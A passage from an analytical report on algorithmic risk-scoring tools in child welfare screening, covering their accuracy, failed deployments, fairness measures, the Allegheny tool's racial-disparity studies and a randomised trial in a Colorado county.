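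This comparison makes the winning models look better than they are, because ordinary regression with hundreds of predictors tends to fit chance patterns in the training data. A harder test would compare them with a rule that a screener could apply by hand, such as ranking families by the number of referrals in the past year. Suppose that rule had a precision of 40% at the same number of flags. The model's precision would then be eight percentage points higher, and the agency could ask whether that gain justifies the cost of linking jail, health and birth records.

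Comparing a model with staff is harder, because staff decisions affect what happens next. Vaithianathan and colleagues scored past Douglas County calls from January 2016 to April 2017 and looked for cases where the scores and staff decisions disagreed. Staff had investigated 46% of the children with the lowest score, and only 0.3% of those investigated entered foster care within two years. Staff had also screened out over 40% of the children with the highest score, and 27% of those screened out were referred again and entered care within two years.

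The second finding is stronger evidence that staff missed something, because these children ended up in care even though the agency had at first left them alone. The first is weaker because an investigation may have brought help that prevented a removal, and staff may have had good reason to visit whatever the family's history. In the Colorado trial county, for instance, the model does not use the current allegation. Grimon and Mills point out that a child with no previous referrals may get a low score even if a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history may get a high score even if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

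A fair comparison would also hold the workload constant. If staff investigate 600 of 1,000 referrals, the developers should compare those 600 with the 600 that the model ranks as highest risk. They would also need an outcome that does not depend on whether staff investigated, such as hospital admissions for injury.

### How predictable are family lives?

Better models may not be able to remove most of these errors. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, to test how accurately life outcomes can be predicted. The data came from a long-running study of more than 4,000 families with children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The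 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered hardship or been evicted, and whether a parent had lost a job or taken job training.

The organisers scored each entry on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using this formula:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model ÷ squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

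A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average outcome scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple regression with four predictors did almost as well.

This is compatible with an AUC of 0.83 in Los Angeles because the two measures use different scales. The published Los Angeles figures allow a rough conversion. If we predict a 57% chance of removal for every flagged child and 9% for every other child, the R² is about 0.17. The same calculation for Allegheny's high-risk protocol gives about 0.13. Using the full range of scores would give a somewhat higher R² than a single flag, but measured this way the tools look much like the Challenge's better results. The tools separate groups with very different average risks but leave most of the variation between individual children unexplained.

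There are good reasons to expect tools built on agency records to be more accurate than models built on the Challenge data. Agencies have hundreds of thousands of records, while the Challenge teams had data on a few thousand families. Agencies also predict two years ahead instead of six, and they know about the crisis that prompted the latest call. The outcome they predict also depends partly on their own decisions. Past contact with an agency probably predicts future contact better than it predicts a child's grades, which raises measured accuracy without making the tool better at predicting harm.

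The finding about simple models seems more likely to apply to child welfare. Three quite different methods tied in Allegheny, and a Danish model described below used only nine of about 300 candidate predictors. Both results are reasons to test a short list of predictors before building a large system, though neither proves that four would be enough.

Text could supply some of the information that coded records leave out. The American models in the table don't use it. The papers on Colorado and Douglas County appeared in 2026, but their models were trained on referrals made between 2010 and 2016. In Colorado, developers could not use the caller's account because the text never reaches the state's servers. A language model could turn such accounts, and years of case notes, into predictors. Text gave no consistent benefit in the What Works study, but the models in that study date from 2020.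 Current language models process text far better, so the result is a poor guide to what a new one could do. Sanders suggested to Community Care that notes are especially likely to change over time as staff leave and ways of working develop. Those changes will continue, so a time-ordered test is even more important for a model that uses notes. Language models also create a new risk of leakage. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on news reports about a child's death, and could then appear to predict that death from notes written in 2021.

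### Four tools that disappointed

The model that Illinois dropped, Rapid Safety Feedback, came from the non-profit organisation Eckerd Connects and a private company, Mindshare Technology. Eckerd had cited "remarkable" results in a Florida county when seeking the contract, according to *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017), a blog post that draws on Chicago Tribune reporting. The tool scored children from 1 to 100 for their risk of death or serious injury within two years. The Tribune found that it gave more than 4,100 children a probability of 90% or more, and 369 a probability of 100%. It had not given a high score to Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old girl who died after at least ten abuse investigations. Beverly Walker, the director of the state's child welfare agency, ended the programme in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", according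 to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017).

The scores were plainly wrong as probabilities. If 4,100 children each had a 90% chance of death or serious injury within two years, about 3,700 of them should have died or been seriously injured in that time. Doyle put deaths attributed to abuse in the whole United States at 1,400 a year. Eckerd Connects replied that the scores showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of severe harm, and that the wording on the state's portal had been confusing. Eckerd thus conceded, in effect, that the tool was never calibrated. It also blamed errors in the state's data. This may be partly right, because the Associated Press (2017) reported that the department wanted to change how it linked investigations and was considering asking for the power to keep records of unproven allegations.

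It is harder to judge whether the tool ranked children badly. Eckerd pointed out that the 4,100 were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed, which is not an excessive number to flag. A few notorious deaths can't establish the tool's recall. If the top 3% had included a fifth of all the deaths, the tool would have caught about seven times as many as random selection and still missed four in five. Neither Walker's reported comments nor Eckerd's statement gives the counts needed to judge the ranking.

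There is less evidence on Los Angeles County's earlier tool, AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment). Wood, a journalist at StateScoop, writes that the county began testing it in 2014 and dropped it three years later, after officials said it was returning thousands of false positives. In a county that large, a count of false positives is informative only alongside the number of true positives and the action that follows a flag. Los Angeles investigated 86,000 children in 2021. If the county flagged a tenth of them with its newer model, at the published precision of 57%, it would get about 3,700 false positives a year.

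Hackney council bought its Early Help Profiling System from a private company, Xantura, and later abandoned it. Community Care gives no accuracy figures for the system. Even an accurate tool can bring no benefit if it flags families whom staff already know, or if the council has no help to offer them. Without test results, outsiders cannot tell whether the system's predictions were inaccurate or the council could not make good use of them.

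Developers in Denmark designed Decision Support to help social workers assess reports about children within 24 hours, and piloted it on 208 cases in two municipalities between November 2018 and February 2019. For *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained the model's formula through a freedom of information request. They found an AUC of 0.75 for an earlier version but no performance figures for the version in the pilot, and the developers declined to share their evaluation or code.

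The label was broad. A child counted as maltreated if, within six months of a report, the child entered care, the authorities received a severe report, or the municipality started a preventive measure. Such measures range from practical help for the family to foster care, and it is unclear which ones the developers included. A severe report could concern physical or sexual abuse, a parent's substance abuse, or a crime committed by the child.

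Hansen and colleagues ran the formula on invented children and found that it depends heavily on age:

| Invented child | Score from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Aged 17, no reports and no history | 8 |
| Aged 12, one report that was not severe | 7 |
| Newborn, one report of a parent's substance abuse | 6 |

In the published weights, nine extra years of age add about as much to a child's score as a report of a parent's substance abuse. In the pilot, a two-year-old referred for suspected neglect got a score of 1, while the social worker rated the risk at 9. Hansen and colleagues suggest that this happens because there are more reports about older children and because babies can't disclose abuse. The label probably contributes too, since a toddler can't commit a crime. The model might therefore predict its label fairly well and still be a dangerous guide to which children need immediate protection.

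Some of Hansen and colleagues' other criticisms carry less weight. The developers standardised the predictors before separating the training and test data, which lets information about the test cases leak into training. The effect is probably small, because standardising uses only averages and spreads, and with about 120,000 reports these would barely change if the developers left out the test cases. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which such mistakes inflated AUC by up to 0.35. Judging by the tool's formula, about 12% of the children in the data had the label, because in a regression of this kind the constant, here 0.1175, is close to the average of the label. Hansen and colleagues instead estimate some 70% from national statistics. If predicted values are read as probabilities, a child with the top score of 10, which starts at 0.24, could have had about a one-in-four chance of an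 event as mild as a preventive measure.

The developers have since built a new version, with a reported AUC of 0.84. Hansen and colleagues report that independent legal experts questioned whether testing it on real cases was lawful, and that the next pilot is on hold.

### Error rates that nobody publishes

Outsiders often can't work out how many mistakes a tool makes. Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (*Beware the algorithm*, 2026) searched 5,393 records for empirical research on predictive analytics in children's services and found 37 studies that met their criteria. Most of the models came with limited information about their development or error rates, and the studies rarely examined bias or the harm from false positives. The review covers published research, so it probably gives too favourable a picture of tools that companies sell to agencies without publishing anything.

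Agencies could publish the essential figures at almost no cost, because four counts for a stated threshold and period are enough to calculate precision, recall and the false positive rate. The Los Angeles report contains enough detail to reconstruct these counts. Among 69,403 test cases, the model would have flagged about 3,900 children who entered foster care within two years and 3,000 who did not. Among the children it would not have flagged, about 5,700 entered care in that period and 56,900 did not.

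## Do errors fall more heavily on some families?

The Los Angeles counts show how many children the model would wrongly flag, but not which families they come from. A tool can be acceptably accurate on average and still make most of its mistakes about one racial group, or about poor families. Black children in the United States are already 88% more likely than white children to face an investigation and over twice as likely to enter foster care by 18, according to research cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues. An agency that adopts a risk score needs to know whether the score will widen these gaps. To find out, it must first decide which errors to compare, which depends on what the agency does to the families it flags.

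### The fairness tree

If a flag leads to removal, a false positive harms a child who would have been safe at home, so the agency should compare false positives across groups. If a flag leads to an offer of voluntary help, a needless offer does little damage, but a child who needs help and is not flagged goes without it. The agency should then compare how often the tool misses such children in each group.

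In 2020, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani turned this reasoning into a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads an agency to a measure. The agency first decides whether it cares about who gets selected or who suffers from errors. If it cares about selection, it can require equal numbers from each group or numbers in proportion to each group's size. If it cares about errors, it asks whether the action is punitive or assistive.

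For a punitive action, the choice of error measure depends on whose position the agency takes. Families it has acted against will want to know what share of those actions were mistaken. Safe families will want to know how likely the tool is to flag them, which is the false positive rate. A whole community might ask what share of all its members the tool wrongly flags.

For an assistive action, the agency can compare groups among the people it did not help, among everyone who needed help, or across the whole community. If it can help only a small fraction of those in need, the tree leads to comparing recall, the share of people in need who get help. Suppose a programme reaches 10% of the children in need in one group and 5% in another. The shares it misses, 90% and 95%, look almost equal, but children in need in the first group are twice as likely to get help.

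An invented example shows how much the choice matters. An agency receives referrals about 1,000 children in each of two groups. In group A, the tool flags 240 children, including 120 of the 200 who would suffer serious harm. In group B, it flags 120 children, including 60 of the 100 who would suffer serious harm.

| Measure | Kind of fairness | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all children flagged | Selection | 24% | 12% |
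| Share of flags that are wrong | Punitive, for flagged families | 50% | 50% |
| Share of safe children flagged | Punitive, for safe families | 15% | 6.7% |
| Wrong flags per 1,000 children | Punitive, for the whole group | 120 | 60 |
| Share of unflagged children who suffer harm | Assistive, for unflagged children | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Share of endangered children missed | Assistive, for children in need | 40% | 40% |
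| Missed children per 1,000 | Assistive, for the whole group | 80 | 40 |

An investigation can protect a child but also intrude on a family, so the agency has to follow both the assistive and the punitive branches. Among children in danger, the tool misses the same share, 40%, in each group. Among safe families, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be investigated needlessly. The specification for foster-care extensions described earlier allowed a difference of at most five percentage points on this second measure, so this tool, with a difference of 8.3 points, would fail.

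An agency could set a limit on each measure in advance. Which limit should be stricter depends on what the agency's visits achieve. If most visits end without any offer of help, an investigation mainly intrudes on a family's privacy, so the limit on the false positive rate should be stricter.

### Why a tool cannot pass every test

The agency might hope to equalise all these measures. In general it can't, if the event is more common in one group than in the other. Let b be the share of a group's children who have the event. The tool's true positives make up recall × b of the group, and each true positive comes with (1 − precision) ÷ precision false positives. Dividing the false positives by the share of children who are safe, 1 − b, gives:

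false positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With a recall of 60% and a precision of 50%, the false positive rate is 15% when the base rate, b, is 20%, and 6.7% when b is 10%. If recall and precision are the same in both groups, the difference in base rates makes their false positive rates differ.

The agency could raise group B's rate to 15% by flagging another 75 safe children. This would help nobody and would cut precision in that group to 31%. The agency would need a better model for group A to lower that group's rate to 6.7% without missing more children in danger. If it raised the threshold for group A alone, it would spare some safe families, but the tool would probably also miss some of the 120 endangered children it now finds. The agency would also be treating children with the same risk differently because of their race. The conflict disappears only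 if the event is equally common in both groups, or in special cases such as perfect prediction.

Mathematics can't settle which inequality to accept. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked 12 parents and social workers. Participants slightly preferred equal error rates to equal shares of high-risk predictions, or to leaving characteristics such as race out of the model. They seldom agreed on which children the model should treat alike when they compared individual cases. Twelve people are too few to represent a county, but the interviews show that an agency can get reasoned answers to this question from non-specialists.

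### Leaving race out

The AFST does not use race as a predictor, so it cannot give two children with otherwise identical records different scores because of race. But other predictors can carry much of the same information. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that analyses data on rights abuses, audited the tool using the county's records. *The Devil is in the Details* reports that 27% of referred Black households included someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households. For any history in the county jail, the figures were 65% and 40%. A model that adds risk for such records will raise Black households' scores more often than other households' scores.

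Developers can remove these predictors too. The auditors retrained the model without any variable recording whether a person had "ever" been in jail, on probation or in certain other county systems. Its accuracy, measured by AUC, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Among referrals naming five or more people, the original model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the "ever" variables narrowed that gap by only about a tenth, from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

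Ignoring race can also hide errors. Among families with the same record, removal may be more common in one racial group than in another. A model that ignores race would then give both groups the same score despite their different risks of removal. Developers need data on race to detect this and may need to include race in the model to correct it.

### The dispute over the Allegheny tool

The tool's own developers found such a difference when they rebuilt the original AFST model and tested it on 14,417 records held out from training (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018, *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*). Among children with the top score of 20, about 50% of Black children entered foster care within two years, compared with 30% of white children. A white child who scored 20 had about the same chance of removal as a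 Black child who scored 18.

At the top of the scale, the tool overstated white children's risk relative to Black children's. This does not rule out that it exaggerates the danger in Black families, because the tool predicts removal, not harm. If agencies and courts remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, a score that tracked danger perfectly would look too low for Black children. The developers considered recalibrating the scores within each racial group, which would predict removal better but also build in any bias in past removals. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledged that removal may be a better stand-in for harm in some groups than in others.

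They also compared error rates at a cut-off that flagged the riskiest quarter of cases. The model ranked children about equally well for most racial groups, but the false positive and false negative rates differed considerably. Mixed-race children had a significantly higher false positive rate. The researchers pointed out that some imbalance was unavoidable, for the mathematical reason given above, and left open which trade-offs the county should make.

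Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone. They took discretionary referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 and assumed that every child with a score of 15 or more would be screened in.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
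|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Screeners who see the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Screeners narrowed the gap mainly by declining to investigate many Black families whom the tool would have flagged. A 2022 GroupLens post of the same title, by one of the researchers, describes a worker who disregarded a ten-year-old prison term because it was no longer relevant.

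The 20-point figure depends on the cut-off. Among cut-offs from 10 to 20, 15 produced the second-largest gap. Cheng and colleagues chose it because the software labelled scores of 15 and above "high risk", and because it would have led to about as many investigations as the county carried out. Workers' decisions had a smaller gap than the tool's at every cut-off tested. The scores came from the first version of the AFST, which displayed the higher of a removal score and a repeat-referral score. Later versions dropped the repeat-referral score, so their gap may be smaller. These gaps are mainly differences in selection rates, so a 20-point gap does not show that the tool was wrong about Black families more often.

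*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) reports the county's reply. Erin Dalton, by then the director of its human services department, called the tool-only comparison a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff used the AFST. County officials also objected that the data were old. The researchers repeated the analysis with newer data and reached many of the same conclusions.

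Dalton was right that the tool never decided alone, but it did set defaults. In the early data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores that triggered a "mandatory" investigation unless a supervisor overrode it. In an unpublished analysis that the county gave the Associated Press, the developers found "no statistically significant effect" of the tool on the racial gap in investigations. The tool may still have had an effect that they could not detect. Vaithianathan, one of the developers, has pointed to a 2019 evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, which suggested that the tool may have modestly reduced some disparities. The evidence available in 2022 was therefore mixed.

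In a 2023 audit, the ACLU and HRDAG argued that some design choices developers treat as technical are policy decisions, such as scoring a whole household by its highest-scoring child. In their example, a caller reports concerns about a five-year-old who scores 5, but a 15-year-old sibling scores 18, so the software labels the family high-risk. When the auditors looked at children individually, Black and other families had similar shares at most score levels. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households were labelled high-risk, compared with 20% of others. Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

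The auditors also objected to predictors linked to disability. The version they studied used three facts from the county's behavioural health records: whether the child had any history there, whether the alleged perpetrator had, and how recently a parent had used such services. Among people whose records were otherwise identical, those with an alleged perpetrator who had such a history scored up to three points higher. Since the records come from public services, they don't show when a parent pays for private therapy. Poverty can also raise a family's score. The first version of the tool used past eligibility for public benefits, which applied to 97% of Black households and 80% of others. Parents cannot remove a predictor based on whether someone "ever" qualified for a benefit or went to jail.

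The ACLU found that removing the behavioural health, juvenile probation and "ever" variables, separately or together, lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to keep those predictors, although removing them could still reduce precision among the flagged families.

The audit is weaker evidence that the tool makes more mistakes about Black families. The gap between 33% and 20% is again a gap in selection. The auditors found worse performance for Black people when they compared rankings across racial groups, but they wrote that they did not intend their measures to show whether the tool was "fair". *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), HRDAG's web page about the audit, makes a stronger claim in its title.

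The auditors asked Allegheny County for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The county's general defence of the tool dates from 2019, when its Department of Human Services published *Response to Ethical Analysis*. In it, the department agreed with two outside ethicists that, because the tool was more accurate than existing decisions, not using it would raise "significant ethical issues". The department still cites the ethicists' review on its web page. Their argument may justify using some model, but it does not justify keeping predictors tied to disability if a model without them is about as accurate.

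### Did the racial gap narrow?

The audit and the tool-only comparison did not measure the tool's effect on real decisions, and the Stanford researchers had limited statistical power to detect one. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that effect with referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child but no Black child. About half of the referrals were Black, in a county where 13.5% of residents are. They then compared the racial gap before and after the tool arrived in August 2016:

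effect on the gap = (Black rate − white rate) after − (Black rate − white rate) before

This works if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. The researchers knew of no other change in the county's screening process at the time and found no steady trend in the gap beforehand. They also adjusted for the allegation, the type of reporter and the children's ages, partly because the opioid crisis had mainly affected white communities.

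The researchers had a second method for removals. Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, so the score can't affect screening in those cases. If judges or investigators had begun to treat Black families differently, the gap in removals should have changed in those cases too, but it barely moved. The researchers subtracted that small change from the change among discretionary referrals. They could do this only for data from 2015 onward, because the county had deleted older records of abuse referrals.

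| Outcome | Gap before, in percentage points | Reduction | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 10.9 | 3.3 | 31% |
| Screened in, for similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 | 3.1 | 48% |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 65% |
| Removed within three months, before and after | 3.7 | 1.9 | 51% |
| Removed within three months, compared with abuse referrals | 3.5 | 1.7 | 48% |

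The effect was largest among families with the highest scores, for whom the software makes investigation the default. Screeners had been less likely to send an investigator to a high-scoring white family than to a high-scoring Black one, and the default narrowed that gap. Differences between individual screeners also shrank. Any effect on removals must have come from the change in which families investigators visited.

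The screening result is fairly solid, although the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned. The reduction lasted at the highest scores. The removal result is less certain. The 95% range for the 1.7-point reduction runs from about 3.5 points to zero, so it is significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use. Outsiders could not see which years or methods the developers' earlier analysis used, so it is unclear why that analysis found no significant effect on screening.

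A gap can narrow because an agency investigates fewer Black families or because it investigates more white ones. In the study's unadjusted figures, the share of Black referrals screened in fell by about four percentage points, while the white share fell by less than one. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, both shares rose by about ten points. This difference may be because Cheng and colleagues compared the tool's first two years with only 2015 and early 2016, and counted children instead of referrals. The gap narrowed in both studies, but the studies differ on whether Black families faced fewer investigations than before.

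Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a false negative when staff screened out a referral and a child named in it entered foster care within six months. They counted false positives in two ways, as the table shows. The percentages appear to be shares of all discretionary referrals, so they are not the standard error rates defined earlier.

| Error | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
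|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Screened in, no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Screened in, no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every kind of error became less common for both groups, and the researchers conclude that the tool probably left both better off. But the racial gaps in these errors hardly changed. The gap in missed cases stayed at 1.5 points, and the gap in investigations without a removal fell from 5.8 points to 5.6. Missed cases fell by 22% among white referrals but only 11% among Black ones, so an agency that regards investigation as protection would conclude that white children gained more. The Stanford evaluation had similar results. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found a smaller racial gap in screening but possibly a larger one in accuracy.

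The researchers defined errors by later removals, so they left out abuse that never reached a court and counted a visit that prevented a removal as a mistake. Any racial bias in removals also biases their error counts. The researchers accept that some removals are mistaken, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often that happens.

Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract to the county and still work with it. They also disclose interests in a data analytics company. These ties don't make the results wrong, and other researchers can ask the county for the same data. But an independent replication would be more valuable than usual, because the developers' earlier analysis reached a different conclusion.

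### The bias of unaided staff

If the county withdrew its tool, screeners would again decide without it. Baron and colleagues measured how fair such decisions were in Michigan by comparing the treatment of Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment if left at home. They called any difference an "unwarranted" disparity. Like Doyle in Illinois, they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to staff. Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment.

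The disparity was concentrated among children who would have suffered further maltreatment at home. It may therefore arise partly because agencies leave white children in danger, whether or not they also remove Black children needlessly. Screeners accounted for at most 19% of the disparity, and the rest arose during investigations. If other places are similar, even a perfectly fair screening tool would leave most of the disparity in place.

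Rittenhouse and colleagues applied a related method in Allegheny. Before the county adopted the tool, staff were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black referral than a white one with the same potential for maltreatment. Afterwards the difference was 6 to 7 points. The estimates are ranges because the county did not assign screeners at random. Racial gaps also narrowed in the Colorado trial, where only 4% of the children were Black.

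Not everyone attributes the national gap mainly to bias. Poverty is strongly linked to maltreatment, and Black families are more often poor. In several studies that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, racial gaps in referrals, confirmed maltreatment and foster care shrank or reversed once researchers accounted for income. This is compatible with Baron and colleagues' finding, because poverty may put more Black children in danger while staff also treat children in equal danger differently.

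Oregon's Department of Human Services began using a statewide screening tool inspired by Allegheny's in 2018 and stopped in 2022, after critics raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. Evidence from Allegheny could not settle whether Oregon's tool had done so, because a different model in a different agency may have a different effect. To find out whether dropping the tool made screening fairer, Oregon would have to compare racial gaps in both needless investigations and missed children before, during and after the tool's use.

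## What changes when workers see the scores?

A risk score affects a family only through what someone does with it. Workers may ignore the score, look at it after they have made up their minds, follow it when the caller's account should have counted for more, or misread it. In the Colorado trial county, a score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14% chance of removal within two years, but Grimon and Mills report that teams seem to have discussed only the number on the 20-point scale. Workers there could also look up nearly all the information behind the score, so an accurate score might have added nothing to what they knew.

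### Risk and benefit

Even workers who understand a score and trust it can choose the wrong families if they simply start at the top of the list, because the child at highest risk is not always the one whom a visit helps most. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm without an investigation | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of serious harm with an investigation | 55% | 10% |
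| Benefit of investigating | 5 points | 20 points |

Suppose an agency has 100 families like A and 100 like B, and can visit only 100 of them. Visiting the families like A would prevent five cases of serious harm, and visiting those like B would prevent 20. A perfect model of risk would still rank every family like A above every family like B.

Families like A probably exist. Grimon and Mills report that 30% of the children with the top score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and many had a case open when the new call came in. One more visit may do little for them. A trial has to measure what happens to the children, because one that counts only how often workers agree with the score could record a success while children are no safer.

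### Random access in one Colorado county

Grimon and Mills ran such a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers went through the latest referrals. They read out the caller's account, looked up the family's history, and talked until they agreed whether to send an investigator. They sent one for about 30% of the children in the trial.

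The trial ran from 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022. When a household first entered the trial, a random draw determined whether the team could see its scores or it joined the control group, whose scores were hidden. It stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Managers encouraged teams to look at the scores but did not require it. Teams wrote down a score in 73% of the cases where they could see one, and they may have looked more often.

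Because access was random, any later difference between the two groups must come from the tool or from chance. The comparison includes children whose teams never looked at the score, so it measures the effect of offering the tool.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked 4,681 children to statewide hospital records. They counted visits starting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit in the first few weeks. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the tool had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

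| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

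All six measures fell, though none of the falls is statistically significant on its own. Grimon and Mills also combined the six into an equally weighted index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). This fall is about a ninth of the gap in the index between children whom the agency removed during the trial and those it did not. The share of children investigated stayed the same, so the improvement did not come from investigating more children.

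Children whose teams could see the scores were less likely to be among the 1% with the most hospital-recorded harm. About 0.6% of them were in this category, compared with about 1.5% of the control group, which is 60% lower (p = 0.004). The published figures imply roughly 16 of the 2,583 children whose teams could see the scores and 31 of the 2,098 in the control group.

### How firm the result is

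Grimon and Mills registered the trial and the six types of hospital visit in advance, but not the index or the analysis of the worst-off 1%. The only average effect in the main results with a p-value below 0.05 therefore depends on a way of combining the measures that they had not fixed beforehand.

Grimon and Mills also tried other ways of combining the six counts of hospital visits. A weighted version of the index gave a p-value of 0.050, and a simple sum of the counts gave 0.051. Counting each visit once, even if it fell into several categories, gave a fall of 13% and a p-value of 0.100. They prefer the index because a count of visits mostly reflects the most common type, and because a child with several kinds of visit is more worrying than a child with one. That argument is sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had made it before the trial.

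The average effect may also come from very few children. Those in the worst-off 1% scored between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean. If they averaged about six, the 0.9 percentage point gap between the groups would account for the whole fall in the index (0.009 × 6 ≈ 0.05). This would not make the result wrong, since these are the children an agency most needs to find, but a few different cases could have changed it substantially.

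The other registered measures add little evidence. Among children under ten, diagnoses that suggest maltreatment without confirming it fell by half, but they were too rare for the fall to be statistically significant. Cancer visits, which the tool should not affect, showed no significant change, though they were even rarer. Grimon and Mills also detected no effect on new referrals or removals, but the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals.

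A technical failure gives better evidence that the benefit came from the scores. For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, workers tried to see a score but the software could not display one. Those children fared only about as well as the control group.

The randomisation went partly wrong. Because of a coding error by a partner organisation, the software overwrote the original assignment of some children in the first five months, and Grimon and Mills dropped 238 of them. They dropped another 243 whose families had several calls before a team first met, because the software had sometimes made a new assignment for each call. In another small group of referrals, the chance of getting the tool depended on the number of siblings, so they compared children with the same number of siblings.

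Dropping children after random assignment can make the groups unequal. The remaining groups were reassuringly similar on about two dozen characteristics, including earlier hospital visits. The final sample still contained some children who had switched groups, including 80 in the control group whose teams could see a score because the household's membership had changed. Under the extreme assumption, unfavourable to the tool, that no child who switched had any relevant hospital visits, the fall in the index shrinks to 0.041 and the p-value rises to 0.101.

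The results also changed between drafts. Earlier versions reported a highly significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others, but this came from a mistake in how a statistics program handled the test. In the February 2026 version, the estimated gaps still shrink by 50% to 80%, but the changes are no longer distinguishable from zero. An earlier draft also found that workers with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. This finding disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow team that never used the tool. Removing them makes sense, but Grimon and Mills chose to do so after an analysis that included them.

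The finding about race is the least secure. In the control group, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap almost vanished when teams had the tool. But only 170 of the children were Black, and the smallest group in the comparison had 23 children. The registered version of the test, which used the full 20-point scale instead of dividing children into high and low scorers, found no significant change.

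The trial is fairly good evidence that access to the score reduced harm in this county, but it doesn't reliably show by how much. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool cost about $280,000 over two years and prevented the maltreatment of about 20 children, which would have cost the public at least $62,500 per child. By that estimate, the tool saved several times what it cost. The figure of 20 children comes from the unregistered result for the worst-off 1%, so the estimated savings are no more reliable than that result.

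### The same number of visits, to different children

Teams with the tool did not investigate high-scoring children more often than teams without it. At each score, the two groups investigated children at almost the same rate. If the tool helped, it must have helped teams choose better among children with similar scores.

There is some direct evidence that teams with access to the scores made better choices about which children to investigate. Investigators, who did not routinely see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access, compared with 6% otherwise. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had less hospital-recorded harm afterwards when the team had access, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, though this difference was not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The children assessed with and without the tool were alike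 at the start, and those left out were not investigated, so the most likely explanation is that teams with the tool left out safer children.

The teams' notes suggest how a score could have this effect even if nobody simply followed it. When teams could see the score, they more often mentioned siblings or custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that place an event in time. Grimon and Mills infer that the score gave workers a quick summary of the family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Almost all the benefits were in harder cases, meaning those where the notes recorded uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital.

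Workers may have been judging whether an investigation would help, as well as how high the risk was. The trial can't confirm this, because it did not assign investigations at random. It also can't rule out that any prompt to consider the family's history would have worked as well as a score. If so, an agency could get the same improvement from a one-page summary of that history, without a model.

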